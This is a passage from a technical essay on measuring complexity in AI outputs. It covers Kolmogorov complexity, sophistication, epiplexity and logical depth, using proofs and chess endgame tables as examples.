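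Research published in 2026 has not removed the obstacle. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, an October survey by Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), lists as an open problem whether a fast algorithm for K^t would show that P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, published the same month by Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), proves that a central question about typical and worst cases of hard problems is equivalent to a question about how precisely one can estimate a version of time-bounded complexity. It also shows that an important class of proof techniques cannot settle the central question. *Quantum Meta-Complexity Is All You Need* (2026) extends the link with cryptography to "one-way puzzles", a quantum counterpart of one-way functions that might exist even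 if one-way functions do not.

A proof that P = NP would show that one-way functions do not exist, and a practical version of it would let people compute time-bounded complexity quickly. A proof that P ≠ NP would not by itself establish that one-way functions exist. The question was still publicly unsolved as of late November 2026, according to Croucher's Newsweek article *Pope Francis Saw the ‘Gates of Hell’*. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported speculation about unpublished results.

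### What a shorter output proves

Upper bounds on complexity are easy to certify, because any program that prints x proves that K(x) is at most that program's length. Shen shows how to approach K(x) from above by running all programs in parallel and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. This length can only fall, and it eventually reaches K(x), but nobody can tell when it has.

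Evidence about gratuitous complexity has the same asymmetry. A shorter output of the same quality shows that the extra length was gratuitous, but failure to find one does not show that the length was necessary. 凤凰网's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that an internal OpenAI model proved in eight pages that Landau–Siegel zeros, a hypothetical exception that had troubled number theorists for decades, do not exist. Bryce Kerr then cut the proof to six pages and Ben Green to five. Green's version shows that three of the original pages were unnecessary, although nothing shows that five is the minimum. Even the saving of three pages counts only if his version takes no more for granted than the original did. Kerr's, for example, relied on a classical result that readers have to look up elsewhere.

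A failed search may still be weak evidence, depending on how good the search was. The deletion tools that people tried on the Riemann proof turned out to be a poor guide, and *The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) offers a possible reason. Silva studies searches that learn about a candidate program only through a score. In the worst case, the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of parts that must change together before the score changes at all. With eight options for each part and ten parts that must change together, there can be more than 280 million candidates. Trimming a proof by small deletions may run into a similar difficulty when a shorter argument requires changing many files together.

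Silva also built a system that searches for short programs that generate number sequences. It accepts a program only if the program is shorter than the data and correctly predicts terms withheld from the search. The system succeeded on 2,383 of 3,914 sequences, but many were duplicates, and it succeeded on only 606 of the 2,095 distinct ones. One success was the centre column of Rule 30, a simple grid process whose output looks chaotic. A 74.5-bit program generates the column's first 500 binary digits, which someone who found no pattern in them might have taken for irreducible data. The system could find short programs, but uncomputability prevented it from certifying that they were the shortest. Silva proves that if one-way functions exist, every polynomial-time method will miss short, fast programs for almost all members of some family of targets.

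Krajíček gives a similar result for proofs. Let h be a one-way function that never sends two inputs to the same output, and let b be one of its outputs. Consider a statement such as "if h(x) = b, then x has property B", where B is easy to check for a given x but hard to guess from b. Someone who knows the input a that produces b can prove the statement briefly by showing that x must equal a and that a has the property. But if an efficient search could find proofs of such statements, it would reveal whether a has the property, which is supposed to be infeasible to work out from b. So for almost every b there is a short proof that no efficient search will find, at least in formal systems that can briefly prove that h never repeats an output.

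Mathematicians do sometimes prove that a long output is necessary, by restricting what the output may contain. The standard example is the pigeonhole principle, which states that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have a hole to themselves if there are only n holes. Resolution is a simple proof system whose only rule is to infer "A or B" from "A or p" and "B or not p". Armin Haken proved that the length of any resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle grows exponentially with n, so that length is necessary within the system.

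That length is no longer necessary if the writer may also introduce new symbols to abbreviate longer expressions. Extended resolution allows this, and in it the pigeonhole principle has proofs of polynomial length. Haken's bound also covers only one family of statements. Krajíček reports a result by Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller that if P ≠ NP, no algorithm can find resolution proofs in time polynomial in the length of the shortest one, so even this simple system would have no fast general method for getting close to the minimum. For some stronger systems, nobody had proved any lower bound like Haken's when Krajíček wrote in 2021. Lean allows new definitions, as ordinary mathematics does, so Haken's result cannot show that any of the remaining lines of the Riemann proof are needed.

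## Separating structure from noise: sophistication, effective complexity and epiplexity

Kolmogorov complexity counts every bit of a shortest description equally. In the proof with 100 independent lemmas, the 525 bits that record their order count as much as 525 bits of argument. A long table of measured constants counts as very complex, although nothing in it is hard to understand. Sophistication, effective complexity and epiplexity are meant to correct this. Each divides a description into a part that states an object's regularities and a part that supplies the remaining detail, and counts only the first part.

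### Two-part codes

Suppose someone tosses a biased coin 1,000 times and gets 900 heads and 100 tails. Writing down the results one by one takes 1,000 bits. The first part of a two-part code gives the number of tails, which takes about 10 bits because there are 1,001 possibilities. The second part identifies the actual sequence among the roughly 6 × 10^139 with exactly 100 tails, which takes another 464 bits. The total is about 474 bits, less than half the length of the plain record.

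The first part is the model, and a more detailed model might do better. Separate counts for the first and second 500 tosses take 18 bits instead of 10. If each half has 50 tails, the separate counts shorten the second part by less than 4 bits, so the extra detail is not worth its cost. If all 100 tails came in the first half, they shorten it by about 108 bits. The minimum description length principle, a method of statistics from the 1970s, generalises this comparison by choosing the model H that minimises the total:

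L(x) = min over H of [ L(H) + log₂ 1/P(x|H) ]

L(H) is the length of the model in bits, and P(x|H) is the probability the model gives the data. A detail belongs in the model only if it shortens the rest of the description by more bits than it adds to the model.

Minimizing the total length does not always determine where the first part ends. One could describe the whole sequence of tosses in 474 bits, call that description the model, and leave nothing for the second part. To isolate the regularities, one must also choose the simplest model among those whose total length is close to the minimum.

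### Sophistication and effective complexity

Andrei Kolmogorov proposed this rule in the 1970s, according to Bédard (2020), in *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication*. A model is sufficient if the two-part description built on it is almost as short as the shortest program for the object. The simplest sufficient model is the minimal sufficient statistic, and its length is the object's sophistication, a term that comes from Moshe Koppel. If the models are finite sets of strings, the definition is

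soph_c(x) = min { K(S) : x ∈ S and K(S) + log₂|S| ≤ K(x) + c }

Here K(S) is the length of the shortest program that lists the members of S and then halts, and log₂|S| is the number of bits needed to pick x out of S. The slack, c, is the number of bits by which the description may exceed the minimum. For the biased coin, S is the set of all sequences of 1,000 tosses with 100 tails. The sophistication is about 10 bits plus the length of a small fixed program, while K(x) is about 474 bits. A fair-coin sequence has almost no sophistication, because the set of all 1,000-toss sequences is a sufficient model. A million zeros also have almost none, because a very short program describes them completely.

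The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd used probability distributions instead of sets as models, and called the length of the model effective complexity. Their model of the tosses would be a coin that lands tails one time in ten. Bédard reports a proof by Paul Vitányi that sets and computable distributions give nearly the same trade-off between the two parts, so the objections to one measure mostly apply to the other.

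Both measures handle the table of constants better than K does. A suitable S is the set of all tables with the same rows, columns, units and number of digits. Describing that set might take a few hundred bits, and the measured values all go into the second part. A penalty on sophistication would therefore not count the constants, however many there were. It would not count the arbitrary order of the 100 lemmas either.

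But useless values are exempt too. If a model adds 10,000 made-up measurements that the task doesn't require, they also go into the second part, and the table's sophistication hardly changes. Separating structure from noise is therefore not the same as separating necessary from gratuitous complexity.

### Slack, proof and the choice of machine

Sophistication is harder to estimate than K, for which every shorter program gives a better upper bound. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, 2014) points out that estimating sophistication involves two linked searches, one for a good model and another for the shortest way to specify x given that model. A better description of x may use a larger or smaller model, so finding one can raise or lower the estimate.

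Strings of n bits with sophistication close to n exist, but the only known way to define them is by a diagonal argument, which constructs a string so that no simpler model accounts for it. No one can prove that a particular string's sophistication is above a certain fixed level, because sophistication exceeds K by at most a constant and Chaitin's theorem rules out such proofs for K.

A different problem is that sophistication can depend heavily on the slack, c. Aaronson and colleagues note that for some strings, a slight increase in c makes the sophistication collapse. This happens with the "antistochastic" strings Bédard discusses, for which no simple model is any help. Take one that is 1,000 bits long and has a Kolmogorov complexity of 600. Apart from small corrections, the only ways to describe it are to use its 600-bit shortest program as the model or to list all 1,000 bits with no model.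 If c is a little under 400 bits, the sophistication is about 600, but once c is a little over 400, the plain list qualifies and the sophistication falls to almost nothing. One remedy is to add c to the sophistication and take the lowest sum over all values of c, which gives this string a score of about 400.

The choice of programming language matters more for sophistication than it did for K. Changing the language changes K(S) and K(x) by at most a constant each, but those changes alter how much slack a given model needs. Since a small change in slack can make sophistication drop sharply, the invariance theorem does not guarantee that two languages will give similar values at the same c.

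The sophistication of an object also isn't the sum of the sophistication of its parts. If you cut the antistochastic string in half, each 500-bit half is incompressible, so it looks like noise and has almost no sophistication. Given the first half, the second has a sophistication of only about 100 bits, but the whole string has about 600. No one has ever given an explicit example of such a string, and ordinary proofs are probably not much like it, but it shows that we can score each section of an output and still learn little about the output as a whole.

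### When computing time is free

The most serious objection concerns objects that simple processes produce. Aaronson and colleagues studied a simulation of cream mixing into coffee. The cream starts on top, and the liquid ends up uniformly brown. In between, the cream forms tendrils and swirls, and most people would call that stage the most complex. Yet the system's sophistication stays low throughout.

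1. Let P be a short program that uses random choices, such as the coffee simulation, and let x be its output after some number of steps.
2. Let S be the set of all outputs that P produces with about the same probability as x.
3. Describing S takes only P itself, the number of steps and the approximate probability, which together come to a few bits more than the length of P.
4. With overwhelming probability, x is a typical member of S, so S captures everything about x that is not random.

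The definition puts no limit on computing time, so listing S could take longer than the age of the universe. For their experiments, Aaronson and colleagues therefore smoothed each picture of the cup and measured the size of the compressed file. The size rose and then fell, as they expected, but it depends on which details someone chose beforehand to smooth away.

The same argument applies to language models. Given the model's weights and the prompt, the program that samples an answer is short. Suppose a 2,000-token answer has probability about 2^−1500. The set of answers with roughly that probability has at most about 2^1500 members, and specifying the set takes little more than the number 1,500, which is about 11 bits. The other 1,500 or so bits record which member the model sampled. A typical answer therefore has almost no sophistication given the model and prompt, whether it is an elegant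 proof or a rambling one. If the model always picks the most likely token, it makes no random choices, and even the answer's K given the model and prompt is close to zero.

Sophistication is close to zero for all four test outputs, so it fails to tell them apart even without taking the model as given. The constants are noise in a simple format. A short program generates the endgame table, so both its K and its sophistication are low. The shortest program is incompressible and therefore formally indistinguishable from a typical random string. A shortest proof of a known theorem has a constant-length description because exhaustive search can find it, and padding the proof with arbitrary lemmas mostly adds noise.

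Aaronson and colleagues suggested limiting the computation allowed for both parts of the description. Their argument then fails, because the observer may not have time to list S.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues show that one cannot add a time limit to sophistication simply by replacing K in its definition with time-bounded K. In Koppel's original definition, the first part of a string's description is a program that must halt on every input. This rules out using a general-purpose interpreter as the first part and moving all the content into its input, because an interpreter never halts on some inputs. With a time limit, one can add a timer to the interpreter so that it always halts. This timed interpreter has a fixed length and works for every string, so every string has the same small sophistication.

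Their alternative, which they published in January 2026, is epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"). It applies to a random variable X, meaning a source that could have produced many different strings, and not to one string. A model is a program P that can both draw samples and calculate the probability of any given string, in each case within a time limit T. Let P* be the model that minimises the expected length of a two-part code:

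|P| + E[ log₂ 1/P(X) ]

The epiplexity S_T(X) is the length of P*, and the time-bounded entropy H_T(X) is the expected length of the second part, E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]. S_T measures the structure that an observer with time T can use, and H_T measures what still looks random to that observer. Giving the observer more time never increases the total, S_T + H_T, but it can increase or decrease S_T.

To an observer with limited computing time, a pseudorandom string is almost entirely noise. Suppose a secure generator stretches a random 256-bit seed into a million bits. The result has low time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, but for such an observer without the seed, H_T is nearly a million bits and S_T is close to zero. Finzi and colleagues prove this.

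1. A model that treats all n-bit strings as equally likely takes a constant number of bits, c, so S_T + H_T is at most n + c.
2. Suppose a fast model gives the generator's outputs probabilities well above 2^−n. Then one can test a string by checking whether the model gives it a probability of at least 2^−(n−t), for some number t.
3. At most 2^(n−t) strings can have a probability that high, so a truly random string passes the test with probability at most 2^−t.
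4. If the generator is secure, its outputs pass hardly more often than that. No fast model can therefore save more than about 2 bits on average, apart from a small term that depends on how secure the generator is.
5. H_T is then almost n, which leaves room for only a constant number of bits in S_T.

Proving that epiplexity can be large has been much harder. Finzi and colleagues show that if one-way functions exist, there are sources whose epiplexity grows at least in proportion to log n. For a trillion bits of data, log₂ n is only about 40. The proof uses pairs made up of a random string and the same string scrambled with a secret key. A model that stores the key can predict the scrambled string from the original, and there are too few very short programs to do as well for every possible key. The proof does not identify a particular source with this property, and the structure it guarantees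 comes from an arbitrary key that has no meaning beyond the scrambling.

### Estimating epiplexity from a training run

Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues restrict the search to neural networks. The storage size of a network's weights would usually overstate how much it has learned, since a huge network trained on a few examples still has billions of weights. They therefore measure the training process instead, in two ways.

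The simpler way is prequential coding. The sender and the receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first piece of data using the network's predictions, and both sides then train on it, so their networks stay identical. They repeat this for each further piece. A piece costs log₂ 1/p bits if the network gave it probability p, which is exactly the network's loss on it. By the end, the receiver has both the data and the trained network. To estimate the network's share, one subtracts what the data would cost under the final network:

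|P| ≈ Σᵢ [ log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ) ]

Here Zᵢ is the i-th piece of data, Pᵢ is the network just before it trains on that piece, and P_M is the final network. On a graph of loss against training data, the formula gives the area between the curve and the final loss. If the loss falls steadily from 10 bits per token to 4 over the first million tokens and then stays at 4, the area is half of 6 × 1,000,000, or 3 million bits. The area is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for a simple repeating pattern, because the loss falls almost at once. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) expresses the same idea when it describes a simple model as one that a network learns quickly.

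The subtraction is not rigorous. Both quantities are upper bounds on Kolmogorov complexities, and the difference between two upper bounds need not be an upper bound on anything. That many bits also may not be enough to reconstruct the network within the time limit. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) partly justifies the subtraction. It proves that when a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the expected excess cost bounds the description length of the trained parameters, in a suitable average sense. Image classifiers can fit their labels that closely, but a language model predicting new text does not, because the next word is always partly unpredictable.

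Requential coding is the more rigorous way. A teacher network trains on the real data, and a student network trains on text that it generates itself. At each step, the student draws numbered candidates using a shared stream of pseudorandom numbers, and the teacher selects one so that the result is distributed like the teacher's own output. The code records only the number of the chosen candidate. On average this takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits, a standard measure of how much the two networks' predictions differ, plus a small overhead. When the predictions match, a step adds almost no bits, however unpredictable the text is.

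Qiu, Finzi and colleagues published the full method in *Requential Coding* in July 2026. For networks with 100 million parameters, they found that its code length per token was 10 to 100 times shorter than that of the plain prequential code, which also encodes the randomness in the data. One limit is that the total code length never shrinks when the student forgets something, so it may include information that the final network no longer has. Another is that the code describes the student and not the teacher.

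Both methods still require choosing the network size and amount of training that give the shortest total code within the time limit. The resulting figures depend on the kind of network and how well the experimenters tuned it. Finzi and colleagues found that prequential estimates were typically several times larger than requential ones, although the two usually ranked data sets similarly.

### What the measurements found

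The clearest experiments use elementary cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps, using 100 million tokens of examples for each of three rules. The rules are about equally short to write down.

| Rule | Behaviour | Entropy H_T | Epiplexity S_T |
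|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Low | Low |
| 30 | Looks chaotic | Near the maximum | Almost none |
| 54 | Complex, with moving patterns that collide | Medium | High |

Silva's search reproduced the centre column of Rule 30 with a very short program. The models had many examples of Rule 30's behaviour and learned almost nothing from them. The same data can thus be simple for an observer who finds the program and has time to run it, but random for other observers.

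Structure is a tiny share of the information in natural data. Finzi and colleagues compared web text, records of chess games and small images, using at most 6 × 10^18 arithmetic operations, 160 million network parameters and 5 billion training tokens. Text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess. The images contained the most information in total but the least structure, because more than 99 per cent of their information was random, such as the exact values of pixels. Qiu and colleagues used the improved method to rank data sets of 5 billion tokens. Text again came first, followed by images, with random strings and trivially repeating strings far behind.

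For larger data sets, Finzi and colleagues extrapolated from published scaling laws, formulas that predict loss from network size and the amount of data. With unlimited computing time, the estimated epiplexity of a data set of 𝒟 tokens grows in proportion to 𝒟^(1−β), where β describes how fast the loss falls as data increases. At β = 0.28, a typical value for text, ten times as much data contains about five times as much structure. This growth is far faster than the logarithmic growth that the theorem guarantees, but the result relies on the prequential estimate and assumes that the scaling laws hold well beyond the range of the experiments.

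More computing time can also reduce epiplexity. In another experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared a network that predicted the final state directly with one that could work through the intermediate steps. When computation was limited, the direct predictor did better. It presumably had to learn a growing collection of patterns and rules for their collisions, and its epiplexity rose. Above a certain level of computation, the step-by-step network did better and the estimated epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because that network had learned the simple rule and had enough computation to apply it repeatedly.

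### From data sets to a reader of outputs

Unlike sophistication, epiplexity gives a sensible account of the endgame table. If the table is treated as a collection of positions, each paired with its best move, epiplexity measures how much structure a predictor needs to get from the position to the move. A predictor with enough time to search the whole game needs little more than the rules. One with less time also needs a stock of patterns and techniques, so the epiplexity is higher for that predictor. This agrees with the ordinary judgment that a hurried player needs the table.

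The other three outputs do not fit so well. Epiplexity is a property of a source or a data set, so it gives no useful score to one particular proof or program. Measuring a large collection of proofs by the same model would describe the model's habits but would not show which proofs had padding. A collection of shortest programs for different tasks would probably look mostly random to a reader with limited time, so its epiplexity would be low even though the programs are unreadable. A collection of measured constants would also have low epiplexity and would rightly escape a penalty, but a collection of made-up constants would escape it too.

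Conditional epiplexity is the closest candidate for this purpose. Finzi and colleagues define it, S_T(X|m), as the structure that an observer still has to add when it already has a fixed string m, such as a trained model. If m stands for what a reader knows, S_T(X|m) is roughly how much the reader would have to learn to predict the outputs as well as the time limit allows. A standard proof technique in number theory would add little for a number theorist but a lot for a beginner. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to simulated markets, notes that the conditional epiplexity of generated data can collapse once the observer has the generating code. Having the code would help a reader only if the time limit were long enough to run it.

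*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar quantity that is easier to calculate to study whether fine-tuning teaches a model something new or only brings out abilities it already has. For a given starting model, the quantity is the total loss on the training examples, each measured when the model first sees it, minus the total loss the final model would have on the same number of new examples. Random labels score close to zero because learning them doesn't help the model predict new examples.

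Donoway and colleagues had a different purpose, but their measure could be used with a reader model. The reader would train on a thousand of another model's proofs, and the score would show how much it had to learn. However, this would measure predictability, and a reader can learn to predict the next line of a proof without being able to find an error in it. Each score would also require a training run, which is slow for a reward that has to judge millions of separate outputs.

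Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026), in *Compositional Objectives*, tested a faster approximation to conditional epiplexity that can be calculated for each batch of training data, and trained image networks to maximise it. They also constructed two representations of the same images that get identical scores, although one allows perfect classification and the other is no better than guessing. A second objective, which rewarded predictability, made the representations far more predictable. A fixed observer's predictions removed 84 per cent of the error on new images, against 19 per cent for the best-performing network trained on the approximation. But a simple classifier using the more predictable representations was right on only 3.3 per cent of ImageNet images, against 7.0 per cent using the other network's. Neither a high score for structure nor high predictability therefore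 guaranteed useful structure, though the networks were small and briefly trained, and the paper concerns internal representations, not written outputs.

### Necessary noise and gratuitous structure

Even a perfect measure of structure would leave the original question open, because structure and noise can each be either necessary or gratuitous.

| | Necessary | Gratuitous |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | The central idea of a proof | A private notation that a model uses throughout its proofs |
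| Noise | Measured constants that the task requires | Made-up constants that the task never uses |

A private notation has rules that a reader can learn from enough examples. It counts as structure, even though translating it into standard notation would remove it without loss. The same is true of an unnecessary layer of abstraction that appears in all of a model's programs.

One experiment by Finzi and colleagues shows how presentation alone can add structure. They wrote records of chess games in two orders, with either the moves or the final position first. The moves determine the position, so both versions contain the same information. With enough computation, the position-first version had higher entropy and higher epiplexity, because predicting the moves from the final position is harder than predicting the position from the moves. Something similar may happen when a model presents an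 argument in an awkward order, as with the proof that Rowan found confusing because its induction ran backwards in time.

One could still use epiplexity as the measure of complexity in C*(q). The gratuitous structure in a collection of outputs would then be its epiplexity minus the lowest epiplexity of any equally good collection. Finding that minimum requires searching for equally good outputs that are less complex, as it does when the measure is length. Separating structure from noise does not shorten this search.

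It is also unclear whether a penalty should reduce epiplexity at all. Finzi and colleagues want to find data with more epiplexity, because a model that has absorbed more structure may be able to reuse it elsewhere. In the chess experiment, the networks trained on the harder version were better at judging which side had the advantage in a position, and about equally good at solving puzzles. Finzi and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study of language models with 1.3 billion parameters, and found that a method of choosing training text that improved performance on other tasks also raised the estimated epiplexity.

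People who read a proof for its ideas want much the same thing. A new idea and a private notation are both structure that the reader does not yet have, so each raises the conditional epiplexity of the proofs that use it. A penalty on conditional epiplexity would discourage both, and among equally correct proofs it would favour those with the least for the reader to learn.

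## Logical depth: the computation behind an output

Neither Kolmogorov complexity nor sophistication accounts for computing time. Epiplexity limits how long an observer may compute, but does not measure how much computation went into making the object. Logical depth measures that computation. The physicist Charles Bennett defined it in 1988 as, roughly, the time a computer needs to produce an object from its shortest description.

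Bennett (2012), in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, compares programs to scientific explanations. The shortest program that prints an object is its most plausible explanation, because any longer program contains assumptions it could do without. The running time of the shortest program is then the number of steps in the object's most plausible history. A simple version of the definition is

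depth_s(x) = min { time(p) : p prints x and |p| ≤ K(x) + s }

where time(p) is the number of steps that program p takes. The significance, s, is the number of bits by which p may exceed the shortest program.

The definition allows this slack because a program only a few bits longer than the shortest may run much faster, as Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008) point out in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*. Suppose the shortest program for a string has 1,000 bits and takes 10^30 steps, while another has 1,005 bits and takes a million. The string's depth is then 10^30 at s = 0 but at most a million at s = 5. Coin tosses would produce the faster program only 32 times less often than the slower one, so the evidence that the slower one produced the string is weak. A change of programming language could even make the faster program the shorter of the two. Slack doesn't make depth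 fully stable, because for some strings one extra bit lowers the depth by an amount that grows faster than any computable function of the string's length.

Under Bennett's own, slightly different definition, an object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that prints it in fewer than d steps can be compressed by at least s bits. Anyone who claims that the object arose in fewer than d steps must therefore accept at least s bits of ad hoc assumptions.

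### Shallow strings and the slow growth law

Printing n symbols takes at least n steps, so no string's depth is much below its length. Ay and colleagues call a string shallow if its depth barely exceeds its length. A million zeros are shallow because a very short program prints them in about a million steps. A record of a million coin tosses is also shallow, because a program that contains the record and copies it out is close to the shortest possible, and copying is fast. Depth is therefore low for both trivial order and pure noise.

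Bennett also used his version of the definition to prove that a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, a result called the slow growth law.

1. Suppose y is d-deep with s bits of significance, and a program q makes y from x in t steps.
2. Take any program p that prints x in fewer than d − t steps. Running p and then q prints y in fewer than d steps.
3. Because y is deep, the combined program is compressible by at least s bits.
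4. Adding q can account for at most about |q| of those bits, so p itself is compressible by at least about s − |q| bits.
5. This holds for every p that is fast enough, so x was already (d − t)-deep, with about s − |q| bits of significance.

For example, if y is 10^15-deep with 200 bits of significance, and a 50-bit program computes y from x in a million steps, then x was already almost 10^15-deep with about 150 bits of significance. A fast process that makes random choices can produce a deep object from a shallow one, but only with low probability.

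Bennett illustrates depth with a flask of sterile nutrient. Adding a single bacterium barely changes the flask's energy but greatly increases its depth, because the bacterium carries evidence of a long evolution. The depth then hardly changes as the bacterium multiplies. Copying a string, or padding it with zeros or random digits, likewise has little effect on its depth. Bédard proves that, on a rescaled measure of time, the depth of a pair of objects is roughly the larger of the first object's depth and the second's depth given the first. A long document is therefore about as deep as its deepest part, and shallow padding doesn't make it deeper.

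By the same law, a language model that answers in a minute can't add much more than a minute's worth of depth. If its answer is deeper than that, the extra depth almost certainly came from the prompt or the model's weights.

### How a chess endgame table is made

Of the four test outputs, K and sophistication worked least well on the endgame table, because both score it close to zero. Programmers build such tables by retrograde analysis, working backwards from checkmate.

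1. List every legal position with the chosen pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move. For king and queen against king there are fewer than 37,200 arrangements, if one ignores rotations and reflections.
2. Mark the positions in which Black is checkmated.
3. Mark every position in which White has a move to a marked position.
4. Mark every position in which Black can move but every move leads to a marked position.
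5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no new positions turn up. The round in which a position was marked gives the distance to mate.

The same procedure finds Black's wins, and the remaining positions are draws. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the smaller tables must exist first. Promotions lead to other tables of the same size. *Op1*, a February 2026 post on the free chess site Lichess, gives the example of rook and three pawns against rook and pawn, which requires 175 other eight-piece endings. Considering only promotions to a queen would reduce that number to 8, but would get some positions wrong.

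The program is short, but the complete seven-piece set of tables covers 423,836,835,667,331 positions and takes up 18.4 terabytes in its most compact common format. Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* reports that generating it took five months on two machines, one of which had 384 threads. If each of those threads ran a billion steps a second throughout, that machine alone performed about 5 × 10^18 steps, or 12,000 per position. By contrast, copying out a random record takes only a few steps per symbol.

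A small part of the table may be nearly as deep as the whole. Consider the results of a million difficult positions chosen by a simple rule. Suppose fast programs need 300,000 bits to reproduce them, but a 100,000-bit program can reproduce them by generating the whole table first. Every fast program then has about 200,000 unnecessary bits, which is overwhelming evidence of a long computation. But nobody has proved that there is no shortcut. Bennett notes that proving an output is very deep would require progress on whether P = PSPACE, that is, whether every problem solvable with a modest amount of memory is solvable in a modest amount of time.

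There are about 3.8 × 10^16 chess positions with eight pieces, and Lichess says that full tables are "not on the horizon". A new partial table by Marc Bourzutschky and Niklas Fiekas covers only positions in which a white and a black pawn block each other's path to promotion. These are 1.3 per cent of the total but make up about half of the eight-piece endings that occur in practice. The files total 63 tebibytes, and Bourzutschky sent them from the United States to Europe on three hard drives. He could not simply email a short program that generates the table, because the table is logically deep and the program would take too long to run.

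### Moves that nobody can explain

In 1991, Lewis Stiller found a six-piece position in which White needs 262 moves to force mate. Researchers at Moscow State University used a supercomputer to find the seven-piece record of 549 moves in 2012, as Zakharov recounts in *On Solving the Problem of 7-Piece Chess Endgames*. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) reports that the longest win Bourzutschky found in eight-piece endings without pawns took 584 moves, though people had expected eight pieces to give wins of more than 1,000.

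Even these counts can include padding. In the 549-move win, White promotes a pawn to a knight after six moves, and the difficult part starts there. Bourzutschky therefore prefers to count the moves until the next capture, promotion or mate. By that count, the seven-piece record is 517 moves, and the eight-piece record, which he found, is 584.

Strong players can't explain the moves in such wins. The chess writer Tim Krabbé called playing through some of Stiller's "an eerie experience" and thought that a grandmaster understood the moves no better than someone who had learned chess the day before. Chessdom, a chess news site, wrote that without the tables no human could beat a modern program from a seven-piece position that takes 545 moves to win. Much shorter play can be just as obscure. Analysts took about thirty years to establish that a single bishop move would have saved the ninth game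 of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov.

People usually explain a chess move by referring to a plan, such as driving the king to the edge of the board. An endgame table contains only results. A move wins because every reply leads to another winning position, and each of those positions wins for the same reason. There may be no shorter explanation that a person could remember and use.

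Some of the difficulty may still be gratuitous. A table that always gives the fastest win will include moves that depend on incidental features of the position whenever they shorten the win. A slower win might follow a plan that players can understand, and it is just as good for a player who only needs to win. But there isn't always a choice of winning moves. In one ending with a rook and pawn against a bishop and pawn, White can force mate in 72 moves, but only one first move wins, and the rest draw.

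### How depth relates to sophistication

The endgame table takes a lot of computation to produce but has almost no sophistication. Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, prove a theorem that explains how this is possible. They convert running times into program lengths by defining bb(t) as the length of the shortest program that runs for at least t steps and then halts. For the table's 5 × 10^18 steps, bb(t) is tiny, because a short program can count to that number and stop. For bb(t) to reach 1,000 bits, t must exceed the running time of every halting program shorter than 1,000 bits, and some of those run vastly longer than the table's computation.

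After this conversion, depth and sophistication are nearly equal for every string. They differ by at most a constant multiple of the logarithm of the string's length, provided the slack may shift by a similar amount.

- Suppose a two-part description consists of a model p and a detail d. Since p halts on every input, it has a longest running time on inputs of d's length. A program only slightly longer than p can run through all those inputs, so it takes at least that long. The converted depth is therefore at most about |p|.
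- Suppose instead that a near-shortest program prints x within the running time of some program q. Collect all the strings that programs of about that length print within the same time. This set contains x, it takes little more than |q| bits to describe, and it works as a model in a two-part description. The sophistication is therefore at most about |q|.

Ay and colleagues use a set like the one in the second half to prove a similar result for effective complexity. Their theorem covers strings that meet a mild technical condition, which most strings do. If such a string has Kolmogorov complexity n and its effective complexity exceeds a low threshold, its depth must exceed a tower of powers, n^n^n…, that is n levels high. The threshold grows roughly with the logarithm of the string's length. Below it, the depth can be as small as one likes. Ay and colleagues compare the jump to a phase transition.

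These theorems explain why sophistication failed to tell the four test outputs apart. An object can be highly sophisticated only if its near-shortest programs would run far longer than any physical computer could. A model could produce such an output only if the structure was already in its inputs or the model was extraordinarily lucky, so a sophistication penalty would have almost nothing to penalize. A penalty on unconverted depth, by contrast, would differ greatly between the table and a list of zeros.

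The equivalence between depth and sophistication is less exact when the computer may also use extra information, such as the task or what a reader knows. Bédard shows that the two can then differ by an amount that depends on how hard it is to extract answers to the halting problem from that information. An ordinary prompt or textbook probably contains few such answers, so the difference may not matter much in practice.

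### Estimating depth by decompression time

Logical depth is uncomputable, but Bennett points out that one can prove that a deep object is deep by listing every fast program that prints it and finding a shorter description of each, which takes exponential effort. Nobody can prove that a shallow object is shallow, because that would require proving that some fast program is incompressible, and Chaitin's theorem rules out such proofs beyond a certain program length. A developer who penalized depth could therefore never prove that an output was shallow enough to avoid the penalty.

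The usual practical substitute is to compress the object with ordinary software and time how long it takes to decompress. Zenil, Marshall and Tegnér (2015), in *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results*, describe several weaknesses of this method. Nobody can know how far the compressed file is from the shortest description. Standard compressors find only statistical regularities, mostly repetition, and miss the short programs that generate the digits of π or even the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4. For strings shorter than a few hundred symbols, the compressed file is often longer than the original and the results are erratic.

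Estimating logical depth from decompression time can fail badly, as chess endgame tables show. Lichess stores the partial eight-piece table in blocks compressed with a standard program, and its server unpacks part of a block whenever someone looks up a position. Lookups are instant, so decompressing the blocks must take far less time than generating them did. Decompression time would therefore make the table look shallow, even though it is one of the clearest examples of a deep object.

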